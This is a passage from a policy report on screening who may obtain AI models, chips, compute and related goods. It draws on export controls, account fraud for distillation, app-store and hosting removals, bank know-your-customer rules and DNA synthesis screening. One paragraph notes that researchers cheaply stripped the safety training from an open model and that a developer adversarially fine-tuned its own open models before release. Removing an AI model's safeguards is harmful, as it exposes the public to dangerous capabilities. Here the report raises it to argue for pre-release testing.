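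Building the check would have taken months. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them submitted an identity document and software could process 98% of the documents, clerks would have to review the other two million. At ten minutes each, that would take about 333,000 hours, or some 170 people working full-time for a year. Americans would have to submit documents too, since the company could not otherwise know that they were American.

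The letter took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties. If a company cannot tell which customers it may serve, and could commit a crime by serving the wrong one, it will refuse them all. An order that depends on a check nobody has built therefore works as a ban. The government may not have minded, since it had already asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But the ban also cut off Americans, whom the letter did not mention, and the security teams that were using Mythos 5 for defence.

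The episode does not support R Street's conclusion that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic shut out every customer in the world within hours, which no chip seller could do. It lacked only the information it needed to block some customers and not others.

A regulator can avoid this by starting from facts that the gatekeeper already has. The exemption of 26 June did so by naming organisations, which Anthropic could match to its accounts, and it covered their foreign employees without requiring anyone to identify them. The government could also have restricted what the model could do rather than who could use it, for example by ordering Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until it had repaired the safeguard. Anthropic already had the systems to do this, and the repair that ended the dispute was a classifier that does not depend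 on the user's nationality.

If nationality is the criterion, companies need time to comply and a standard of proof. The 2024 cloud proposal allowed 180 days for a comparable order. The standard of proof matters because checking passports is a very different duty from collecting tick-box declarations. Reddie notes that this kind of regulation makes developers gatekeepers but leaves open how much diligence they owe. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Some may now build such controls in case another letter arrives, which would mean collecting identity documents that no published rule requires.

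### What account checks did not stop

Identity checks can fail even when a company has had years to prepare them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, although Anthropic blocks access from China. The developers were collecting material for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers.

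| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Over three months that would be about seven a day, which looks like ordinary customer use. Anthropic says the developers used commercial services that resell access and spread the traffic over many accounts, both on Anthropic's own service and on cloud platforms that offer its models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

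A check at sign-up determines whether a person or company may have an account. It doesn't reveal that thousands of acceptable-looking customers are working for one forbidden customer, just as a chip seller's checks don't reveal the real buyer behind a well-prepared front company. Fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three. Vetted tiers could be exploited in the same way, because special treatment for researchers gives impostors a reason to pose as them.

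Monitoring worked better than admission checks. Anthropic noticed huge numbers of prompts of the same narrow kinds, coming from accounts that shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But closing an account does not recover the answers its users have already collected.

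These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and it uses them to support its case for export controls. Its detailed account of how it traced the traffic makes it credible that the campaigns took place, but provides much less evidence of how much they improved the three companies' models.

### How much the copying matters

Sokhansanj takes up that gap in Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*.

 

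The article argues that distillation is not theft, because the copier never obtains the weights or the code, and that copyright, patent and trade-secret law do not fit the practice well. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation vital to open models.

Sokhansanj's main evidence that copying may matter less than claimed is that DeepSeek, whose models are among China's strongest, accounts for under 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. This undercuts the idea that Chinese progress depends on the volume of copying, but a count of exchanges is a crude measure. DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers, and those grades can be more useful in training than routine coding examples. Anthropic could also count only the traffic that it detected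 on its own models. Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to measure how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities, and whether it removes safeguards, before Congress adopts stronger measures.

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, apparently H.R. 8283, which would authorise sanctions. The bill was still a proposal when Sokhansanj wrote in July. Sanctions might punish a company that Anthropic has identified, but they would do little to help a developer recognise the next false account.

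Existing law may be more useful against the accounts used for copying than against the copying itself. Breaking a website's terms of service does not generally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, but using a false identity to get back in after the developer has cut off access might. An identity check can be worth having even if some people get past it, because their deception gives prosecutors a clearer case.

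Developers could also share information, since a network that one company bans can move to another. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. But competitors who exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, so Sokhansanj proposes a narrow safe harbour for sharing evidence of fraudulent access.

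## Screening the release and distribution of models and apps

MiniMax had to use fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, but anyone can download MiniMax's own open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse anyone access to them, so screening has to happen before publication or at companies further down the supply chain, such as download sites, app stores and payment firms.

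### Publishing, hosting and offering an app

A start-up in Lyon might train an image model and publish the weights on Hugging Face, which hosts the file for download. A company in Madrid might then build a photo-editing app on the model and submit it to Apple. A law could require a check at each step, but the effect of a refusal depends on the step.

| Act | Who could screen | If refused beforehand | If removed afterwards |
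|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | The developer or a licensing office | The file stays private | Existing copies keep working |
| Hosting weights | The download site | The uploader needs another site | Casual downloads fall; copies can move elsewhere |
| Offering an app | The app store, importer or payment firm | The maker has to sell through the web | New installations and updates stop |

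Removing a published file works only if nobody who downloaded it puts it back online, and the chance that somebody will rises with the number of downloads. If one downloader in a thousand would repost the file, the chance that it reappears is about 10% after 100 downloads, 63% after 1,000, and over 99% after 5,000. A site would therefore have to remove a popular model within hours of its publication.

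Removal is least effective for the files that one person can misuse at home, partly because they are small. An add-on file that teaches an image model one person's face is small enough to send through a messaging app. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, so few people can store and share them, and running the model requires an expensive server.

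### The US classification for model weights

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the US list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights, because the EAR generally exclude technology that is freely available to the public. A US developer would have needed a licence to send covered weights to an Indian company, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

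Although the rule was meant to keep powerful models from China, BIS did not restrict open weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed the risks at the time. The entry would still have restricted private transfers of models that developers wanted to keep closed.

BIS never enforced entry 4E091. The entry was still in the regulations when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the government relied on other powers. The November 2026 rule then deleted the entry, according to Morrison Foerster. US export rules now cover the chips that large models need but have no classification specifically for the models.

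### China's draft export list

China has moved in the other direction. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of export controls on technology, which dates from 2001. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the version before the draft, has one part for technologies that nobody may export and a much longer part for restricted technologies, which exporters need a licence to export.

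*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's draft export controls would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security. The draft would restrict exports of models trained on "important data", whatever their size. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of AI that generates and alters malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover AI agents serving national defence, critical information infrastructure and core government affairs.

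For a restricted model, the treatment depends on how it leaves the country. The table follows the ministry's answers in Xinhua.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API access, apps, websites, online software services | Outside the controls |
| Light versions that run on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
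| New open-source release | Near-automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for a near-automatic licence |
| Other installation abroad | Ordinary licence |

The ministry counts it as an export when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Letting a foreigner send requests to a model in China does not count, so China avoids the dispute over whether using a model amounts to exporting it. The leniency towards open-source releases is harder to explain on security grounds, since publication is the one form of export that nobody can reverse. The ministry says it wants to support open-source innovation, and Chinese developers have won many foreign users with open models.

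The numerical criteria would cover few of the models released so far. Stan lists them as more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, more than two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Assuming 40% utilisation, DeepSeek's V3 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its final training run, a twenty-fifth of the compute threshold, and it has only 671 billion parameters. Only the ranking criterion could have caught it, but a developer cannot calculate a model's rank in advance, because the rank depends on the chosen test and on what competitors release in the meantime. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, though, a ranking does not become outdated as training methods improve.

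Since 16 October, exporters have had to register listed technologies on a ministry website before sending them abroad, a requirement that lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministry says in its longer published answers that it wants to learn what companies plan to export and to guard against possible risks. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

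财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some forthcoming models as well as recent ones. The check can therefore happen before a model is published, when a refusal can still prevent its release. The speed of registration suggests that officials checked paperwork rather than testing the models, though they may already have known both companies' models. A start-up founder told 财联社 that smaller firms previously had to judge for themselves what was allowed, and had often been cautious abroad as a result. Quick registration may be a relief to them.

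Officials can slow down a near-automatic licence without changing the list of technologies. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is showing it could stop the flow of open models, on which many foreign start-ups and research institutions depend. Officials had already discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to a July Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

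### Checks before a product enters a market

Besides controlling exports, a government can require checks on imports. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers.

Under Article 23 of the Act, a Spanish company that imports applicant-ranking software from Texas, for example, must first verify that the American developer has had the system assessed against the Act's requirements, has written the technical documentation and has appointed a representative in the EU. The software also needs a CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity), a signed declaration and instructions. A distributor that resells the software in Portugal has a lighter duty under Article 24, which is to check the mark, the declaration and the instructions, and whether the developer and importer have put their names on the product. Neither company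 may supply the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules.

These are document checks, which a small importer can manage. They would catch a developer that ignored the Act, but probably not one that tested its software poorly but completed the paperwork correctly. The importer must keep the main documents for ten years, which at least helps an inspector later.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. On that timetable, importers still have about a year to prepare. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. Those whose models pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, even if the weights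 are open, but they don't need permission to publish.

China screens services at home through a separate system. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI as China's most important AI regulations. The generative AI measures, which took effect in August 2023, apply a filing requirement to public services that could influence public opinion. A company must complete a security assessment and file such a service with the authorities before offering it to the public. Shortly before the measures took effect, Apple removed ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024.

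An app store can easily check whether a service has been filed, but it is less clear how much filing protects users. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the generative AI measures offer the Chinese public little protection and serve partly to inform and coordinate the industry. A filed service has passed an assessment, but that assessment largely concerns political content and does little to show whether the service can help somebody write malware.

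Since September 2025, national measures on labelling AI-generated content have also required app stores in China to ask makers who apply for a listing whether their app generates content with AI. If it does, the store must check the maker's materials on how it labels that content. A reviewer can do this in minutes, since the label is either visible in the app or missing. A maker can still deny that its app uses AI, or switch the labels off in an update.

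### What happened after removals

Hugging Face lets anyone upload a model, scans files for malicious code and acts on complaints from users. Uploaders can "gate" a model so that people must give contact details, and sometimes wait for the uploader's approval, before they download it. This screening is voluntary, and the uploader may have no way to verify the information people give. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, after users had already downloaded it.

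*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded the add-ons almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of them depicted women. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on an ordinary computer.

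In May 2025, after years of complaints had failed to bring about a ban, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor still dropped it that month because it allowed other explicit AI images. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number in the Oxford study. This fraction is only a rough estimate of how much came back, because the two counts used different methods and neither includes copies on private computers.

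Payment firms have great power over what sites can sell, but they are poor judges of content. In July 2025 itch.io, a shop for independent video games, hid all its adult games from search after payment companies raised concerns about some of them. Itch.io needed to keep its card payments and had no time to review the games individually. A site that sells AI models would face the same choice and would probably hide lawful work too.

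App stores can inspect the product itself, but they missed many apps that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could do this, many of them in both. People had downloaded these apps more than 700 million times in total. That figure overstates the harm, because many of the apps also had innocent uses, such as making short videos.

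After the report, Apple removed 28 of its 47 apps and Google suspended 31 of its 55, a little under 60% in each case. Apple later restored two whose makers had submitted changed versions. An outside group had identified the apps using a list of search terms and some test photographs. Both companies already had rules against such apps, so their reviewers had either not tested them properly or not recognised what they could do.

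The stores were more cautious with a large company. That same month, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps, but the stores kept them. X restricted the feature after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. A store loses little by removing a small face-swapping app, while removing X would anger millions of customers and some politicians.

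Makers can also avoid app stores by offering their tools on websites. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 sites that offer to undress people in photographs and found that 62 of them used hosting or content-delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. These companies could withdraw their services from a site, as an app store can remove an app. Other providers exist, but they may cost more or work less well.

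The EU's May 2026 agreement would also ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A ban gives stores and hosting companies a clearer criterion than their own policies. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers only the images, so the apps and models that made them can stay online.

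### Whether to check weights before release

One argument for leaving open weights unscreened is that they help research. Outside scientists can examine a downloaded model's internal workings, repeat one another's tests and study the model for years without the developer's permission. Yuyuan Tantian adds that testing a model for safety takes far less computing power than training it, so open weights let many more institutions look for dangers. This is a good argument, but the lower computing requirement also makes screening before release more affordable, since a regulator would not need a developer's budget to test a model.

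Open models also limit the power of the leading developers. A hospital that can run a free model on rented servers has an alternative if API prices rise. Released weights can't be recalled, which makes them hard to control but also protects the people who rely on them. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, companies that ran downloaded models could keep using them. If the Chinese government stopped new releases, foreign users would keep the Chinese models they already have.

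The argument for screening open models before release is that users can remove their safeguards afterwards. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200, using a single chip. A developer's assurance that its open model refuses dangerous requests is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to release. To be useful, screening would have to include removing the refusals and then measuring what the model can do. OpenAI did this voluntarily before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained them further to make them as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that they stayed below its own threshold for high risk. However, OpenAI was assessing its own models and could have published them whatever the result.

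How much harm a release adds depends on what people can already download. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Models have since become much more capable, particularly at finding software flaws, so the conclusion needs new evidence to support it. The open models of late 2026 trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

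A compute threshold alone would be a poor way to choose which models to check. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute published in 2025, took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in China's draft. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data because they worried about misuse, but a screening rule based only on size would not have required them to do so.

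A narrow check seems justified for new models that are close to the most capable available or trained for sensitive work in biology or cyberattacks. A public body should examine these models within a short deadline and compare them with what is already free to download. Nearly all open models would not be screened, but the check would still delay some harmless ones, and examiners will sometimes miss an ability that users discover later.

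The check would bind only developers within the government's reach. A US law could require Hugging Face, an American company, to refuse large models without a certificate, wherever they come from. But Chinese developers could still publish them on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-hosting site, and American users could download them there.

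## Learning from banks and DNA synthesis companies

Most of the screening duties on AI companies are too new to have produced results, but two other industries have screened for much longer. US banks have kept records and filed reports for the government since the 1970s, and companies that make DNA to order began checking orders in the mid-2000s. Egan and Heim took their KYC scheme for cloud providers from banking. A bank usually has to infer a crime from the movement of money, whereas a DNA company can examine the ordered sequence before making it.

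### What a bank has to do

When a woman opens a bank account for her used-car dealership, the bank must collect her name, address, date of birth and identification number, and find out who else owns at least 25% of the business. It then verifies this information until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows its customer. The Department of Commerce used the same phrase and the same 25% threshold in its 2024 cloud proposal.

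After that, software monitors the account. If the dealership normally deposits $20,000 in cash a month and then deposits $300,000 in one month, the software raises an alert and an employee looks into it. A bank that suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more must send a suspicious-activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days. The bank can keep the account open, but it may not tell the customer about the report. The law protects the bank from being sued for filing one.

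Examiners from the bank's regulator usually visit every 12 to 18 months. They read the bank's procedures, sample its files and check that employees investigated the alerts. They test how the bank works, but they don't measure how many launderers got past it, and a serious failure can last for years. TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years, according to the Justice Department. The bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

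### How much banks report and what comes of it

US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. In 2017, 19 banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. If both rates applied everywhere, one alert in 625 would lead to a follow-up. But investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so banks may not know about every follow-up.

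Banks' compliance costs are hard to estimate. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated that financial-crime compliance cost institutions in the United States and Canada $61 billion in 2023, but that figure includes other duties, such as sanctions screening. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 11 banks and found costs in 2018 ranging from about $14,000 to about $21 million. The three smallest banks spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, while the three largest spent less than 1%. Screening is therefore a greater burden for small firms, though the difference at these banks was modest.

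Authorities recover very little criminal money. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that EU countries confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014, and in 2023 it estimated that the share was still below 2%. The researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy had an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances worldwide, and that compliance cost over a hundred times what authorities recovered.

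All these percentages depend on guesses about total criminal income. Recovery also depends on police and courts, and the figures leave out crimes that people abandoned because the money was too hard to hide. Even so, the recovery rate is too low for designers of an AI regime to assume that identity checks and reports will stop most of what they target.

The reports are more useful to investigators than the recovery rate suggests. GAO surveyed six federal law-enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% of their investigators had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018, often to identify new suspects or expand a case. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, say that in about 87% of the investigations they recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the main suspect had a related bank filing. Those filings include routine reports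 of cash transactions above $10,000, so the 87% figure doesn't show that banks started the cases.

Reports from many banks can also help officials map a network that no single bank could see, although the reports do not themselves stop the transactions. In August 2025 FinCEN published an analysis of about 137,000 reports, covering five years, that it linked to suspected Chinese money-laundering networks. The reports involved about $312 billion in transactions.

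### Crying wolf and closing accounts

A bank that fails to report a launderer risks a large fine, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time, so banks have good reason to report whenever they are in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts called this "crying wolf" in a 2011 paper and showed that higher fines can leave investigators with less information. If banks report nearly everything, investigators can no longer tell from the reports which cases matter. One remedy he proposes is charging banks a fee for each report.

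In October 2025, FinCEN and the US banking regulators tried a milder remedy by telling banks that they did not have to document a decision not to file a report. That removes some of the paperwork that made filing the easier choice, but it doesn't change the fine for missing a launderer.

A bank can also reduce its risk by closing the account, a practice often called "de-risking". GAO estimated that 80% of banks along the US southwest border closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that small money-transfer firms and charities that work abroad were among the customers most affected, and that profitability was a main cause. For example, a small, lawful charity that sends money to Somalia may earn a bank less than the bank spends on checking it.

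### How a DNA company checks an order

When a university laboratory orders a gene for vaccine research, the supplier's software compares its DNA sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist may need to judge whether that stretch is harmful, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones. The 2024 US framework let suppliers exempt sequences with no known risk and choose their own software, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

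If the match is a real concern, the supplier can ask where the customer works, what the project is and who will use the DNA. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, recommends verifying the legitimacy of everyone who receives a sequence of concern, including the end user, and keeping records whenever any party passes the material on. A vaccine laboratory with a good explanation still gets its gene, so a match works like a red flag in export control.

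### Tests of DNA screening

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 DNA synthesis providers had fulfilled a test order that proper screening should have stopped. Screening was voluntary then, so the result is better evidence of how companies behave without a binding duty to screen than of what good software can do.

The software had gaps too. A study led by Microsoft researchers, published in *Science* in October 2025, found that screening tools missed many harmful protein sequences that AI had altered. The researchers told the toolmakers before publishing so that they could fix the tools, which then detected on average 97% of the altered sequences most likely to remain harmful.

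*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) then retested four repaired tools. Two reliably detected altered sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, which was better than the US framework requested, and the other two performed better after upgrades. Horvitz still calls for new kinds of screening because AI protein-design tools keep improving.

Within about two years, outside testers exposed a failure in DNA synthesis companies' practice and a flaw in their software, and toolmakers largely fixed the software flaw. Bank examinations produce no comparable figure, because nobody has a complete list of launderers from which to calculate the share that a bank's software detects.

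### From voluntary checks to legal duties

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes US screening as a series of reactions to events. Scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and companies began using screening software a few years later. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden's 2023 order on AI then made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, which left the rules uncertain for 18 months.

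The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory) only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify: check its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener.

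Several things change as a result.

- Suppliers used to vouch mainly for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screeners, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.
- NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks.
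- The screener, as well as the supplier, will report to authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier can't keep a flagged order quiet.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

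The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so it provides no evidence yet of what mandatory DNA screening achieves. It also leaves out privately funded buyers. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and according to the policy's preamble, careful companies have had to compete with those that skip the checks. Large US synthesis companies support a law for the whole market, probably partly for commercial reasons, because a company that already pays for screening benefits when its rivals have to pay too.

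*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other doubts from American scientists. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verified screening real progress but is unsure that NIST will get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones. The Chip Security Act would leave a similar gap for chips already smuggled.

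Bills in both houses of Congress would cover private buyers as well. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader system. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains that the bill would bind every provider selling to US customers and set up audits and adversarial tests. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening. NTI hopes for a law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

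The European Union has only a proposal so far. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would impose screening and reporting duties on sellers of certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains. National inspectors could make test purchases, including online. Member states could fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide annual turnover for intentional or negligent violations.

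*European biotech act* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) listed the regulation as still in progress in April. *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (Euronews, 2026) reported an agreement in June on a companion directive, which does not contain the screening duty. In guidance from October 2024, the British government asks suppliers to screen but does not require them to.

US policy may affect foreign suppliers before their own governments act. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that companies abroad may adopt screening because they want access to American customers, even if no treaty requires it.

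### Where AI resembles each case

The AI supply chain has features of both regimes, and they vary by stage.

| | Banks | DNA synthesis | Chip sales | Rented compute | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of what is forbidden | Low, because the bank must judge suspicion | High for listed sequences | High for the chip and destination, lower for the owner | High for capacity, lower for owner and purpose | Low, because attackers and defenders ask similar things |
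| Number of gatekeepers | Thousands | Dozens at least | One dominant designer, many resellers | Three large firms, many smaller ones | A handful of leading developers |
| Ease of switching supplier | Fairly easy | Easy in the 2024 test | Hard among designers, easy among resellers | Fairly easy | Easy if a rival or open-weight model will do |
| Independent testing | Examiners check procedures | Test orders measure results | Inspectors mainly check buyers | US rules require none | Outsiders test safeguards, but account checks less often |
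| Sharing of refusals | Banks may share suspicions | Reports go to the government | BIS publishes lists of restricted parties | US rules require none | Some developers share technical signs of abuse |

Checking a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and destination is like comparing a DNA order with a list of dangerous sequences. Software can do most of the checking, and an outsider can verify it. Identifying the buyer's ultimate parent company is more like a bank's customer checks, because the customer supplies much of the evidence and may be lying.

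An experiment with firms that set up shell companies shows how badly such ownership checks can fail. For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of these firms in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. The shell companies these firms create can hide a chip buyer's real owner, though the experiment did not test chip sellers or cloud providers themselves.

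Screening customers who rent compute requires both kinds of check. An operator can count a customer's chips as reliably as a DNA company can read an order, but it has to judge who owns the customer and why it wants the compute, as a bank would. If a government asked operators to report anything suspicious, it would probably get the same defensive reports that banks file, and most would be false alarms because forbidden customers are rare. Egan and Heim proposed that operators report only customers that match high-risk profiles set by the government. This would reduce needless reports, although smugglers could try to learn the profiles and avoid matching them.

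Like a DNA synthesis company, an AI developer can see each request and, if it looks dangerous, ask who the customer is and why they need the answer. Vetted tiers for security researchers already work roughly like this. But developers have no agreed list of forbidden requests comparable to the sequences of concern, and they handle far too many requests for a specialist to review each match. DNA screening is therefore a better template for a narrow field, such as requests about particular pathogens, than for everything people ask a chatbot.

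Sharing refusals would make it much harder for a customer to evade screening by trying one provider after another. Suppose five cloud providers each detect a disguised customer nine times out of ten. If their checks are independent and they share no information, a customer who applies to all five has a 41% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). If the first provider to detect the customer could warn the others, that chance would be much closer to 10%. The providers' checks won't be fully independent, but sharing would still help.

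US banks can share information about suspected money laundering with one another, and the law protects them from lawsuits if they follow the procedure, though they may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious-activity report. Cloud providers have no equivalent protection, and Egan and Heim asked the government to explain how they could share such information without breaking antitrust law. Sharing also makes mistakes worse, because a start-up that one provider wrongly refuses could lose access everywhere. The start-up would need a way to see and correct its record, which bank customers often lack.

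AI regulators could copy test orders more directly than any other feature of DNA screening. BIS could set up a company with a concealed Chinese parent, have it ask a sample of foreign operators for more than 12,000,000 TPP, and record how many identify the parent. This would measure how well operators detect concealed ownership, which paperwork cannot do. However, publishing each operator's result would show smugglers which operators are easiest to deceive.

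DNA policy faces the same conflict between secrecy and disclosure. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio want rules and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. But a public list of approved suppliers helps honest laboratories comply. A regulator of cloud providers could publish the overall pass rate and give each company its own result privately.

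Monrad and colleagues also want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. US chip and cloud rules have no comparable targets, so officials could count licences and fines for years without knowing whether sellers had become better at spotting forbidden buyers.

The same group concedes that new technology could make DNA screening less reliable than it once hoped. It is therefore looking for better ways to report signs of misuse to the police, which it considers increasingly important alongside refusing orders. Banks do this kind of reporting best, and cloud providers and model developers could also report what they notice after the first check.

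The DNA policy's method of enforcement might also work for AI. It binds buyers who depend on federal money, which gives suppliers a reason to change their behavior if they want to keep those buyers. The US government could similarly require federally funded researchers to rent compute only from providers that screen all their large customers. Congress would not need to regulate every provider, but the method would have little effect on a provider in Johor with no American researchers among its customers.

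## Making firms carry out the screening

Sellers can profit from screening customers badly, because proper checks cost money and lose them the sale when a customer fails, while a fine comes only if somebody later finds out where the goods went. Whether a screening duty works therefore depends on how large the penalties are, how often the regulator catches violators, and whether careful firms end up better off than careless ones.

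### When breaking the rule pays

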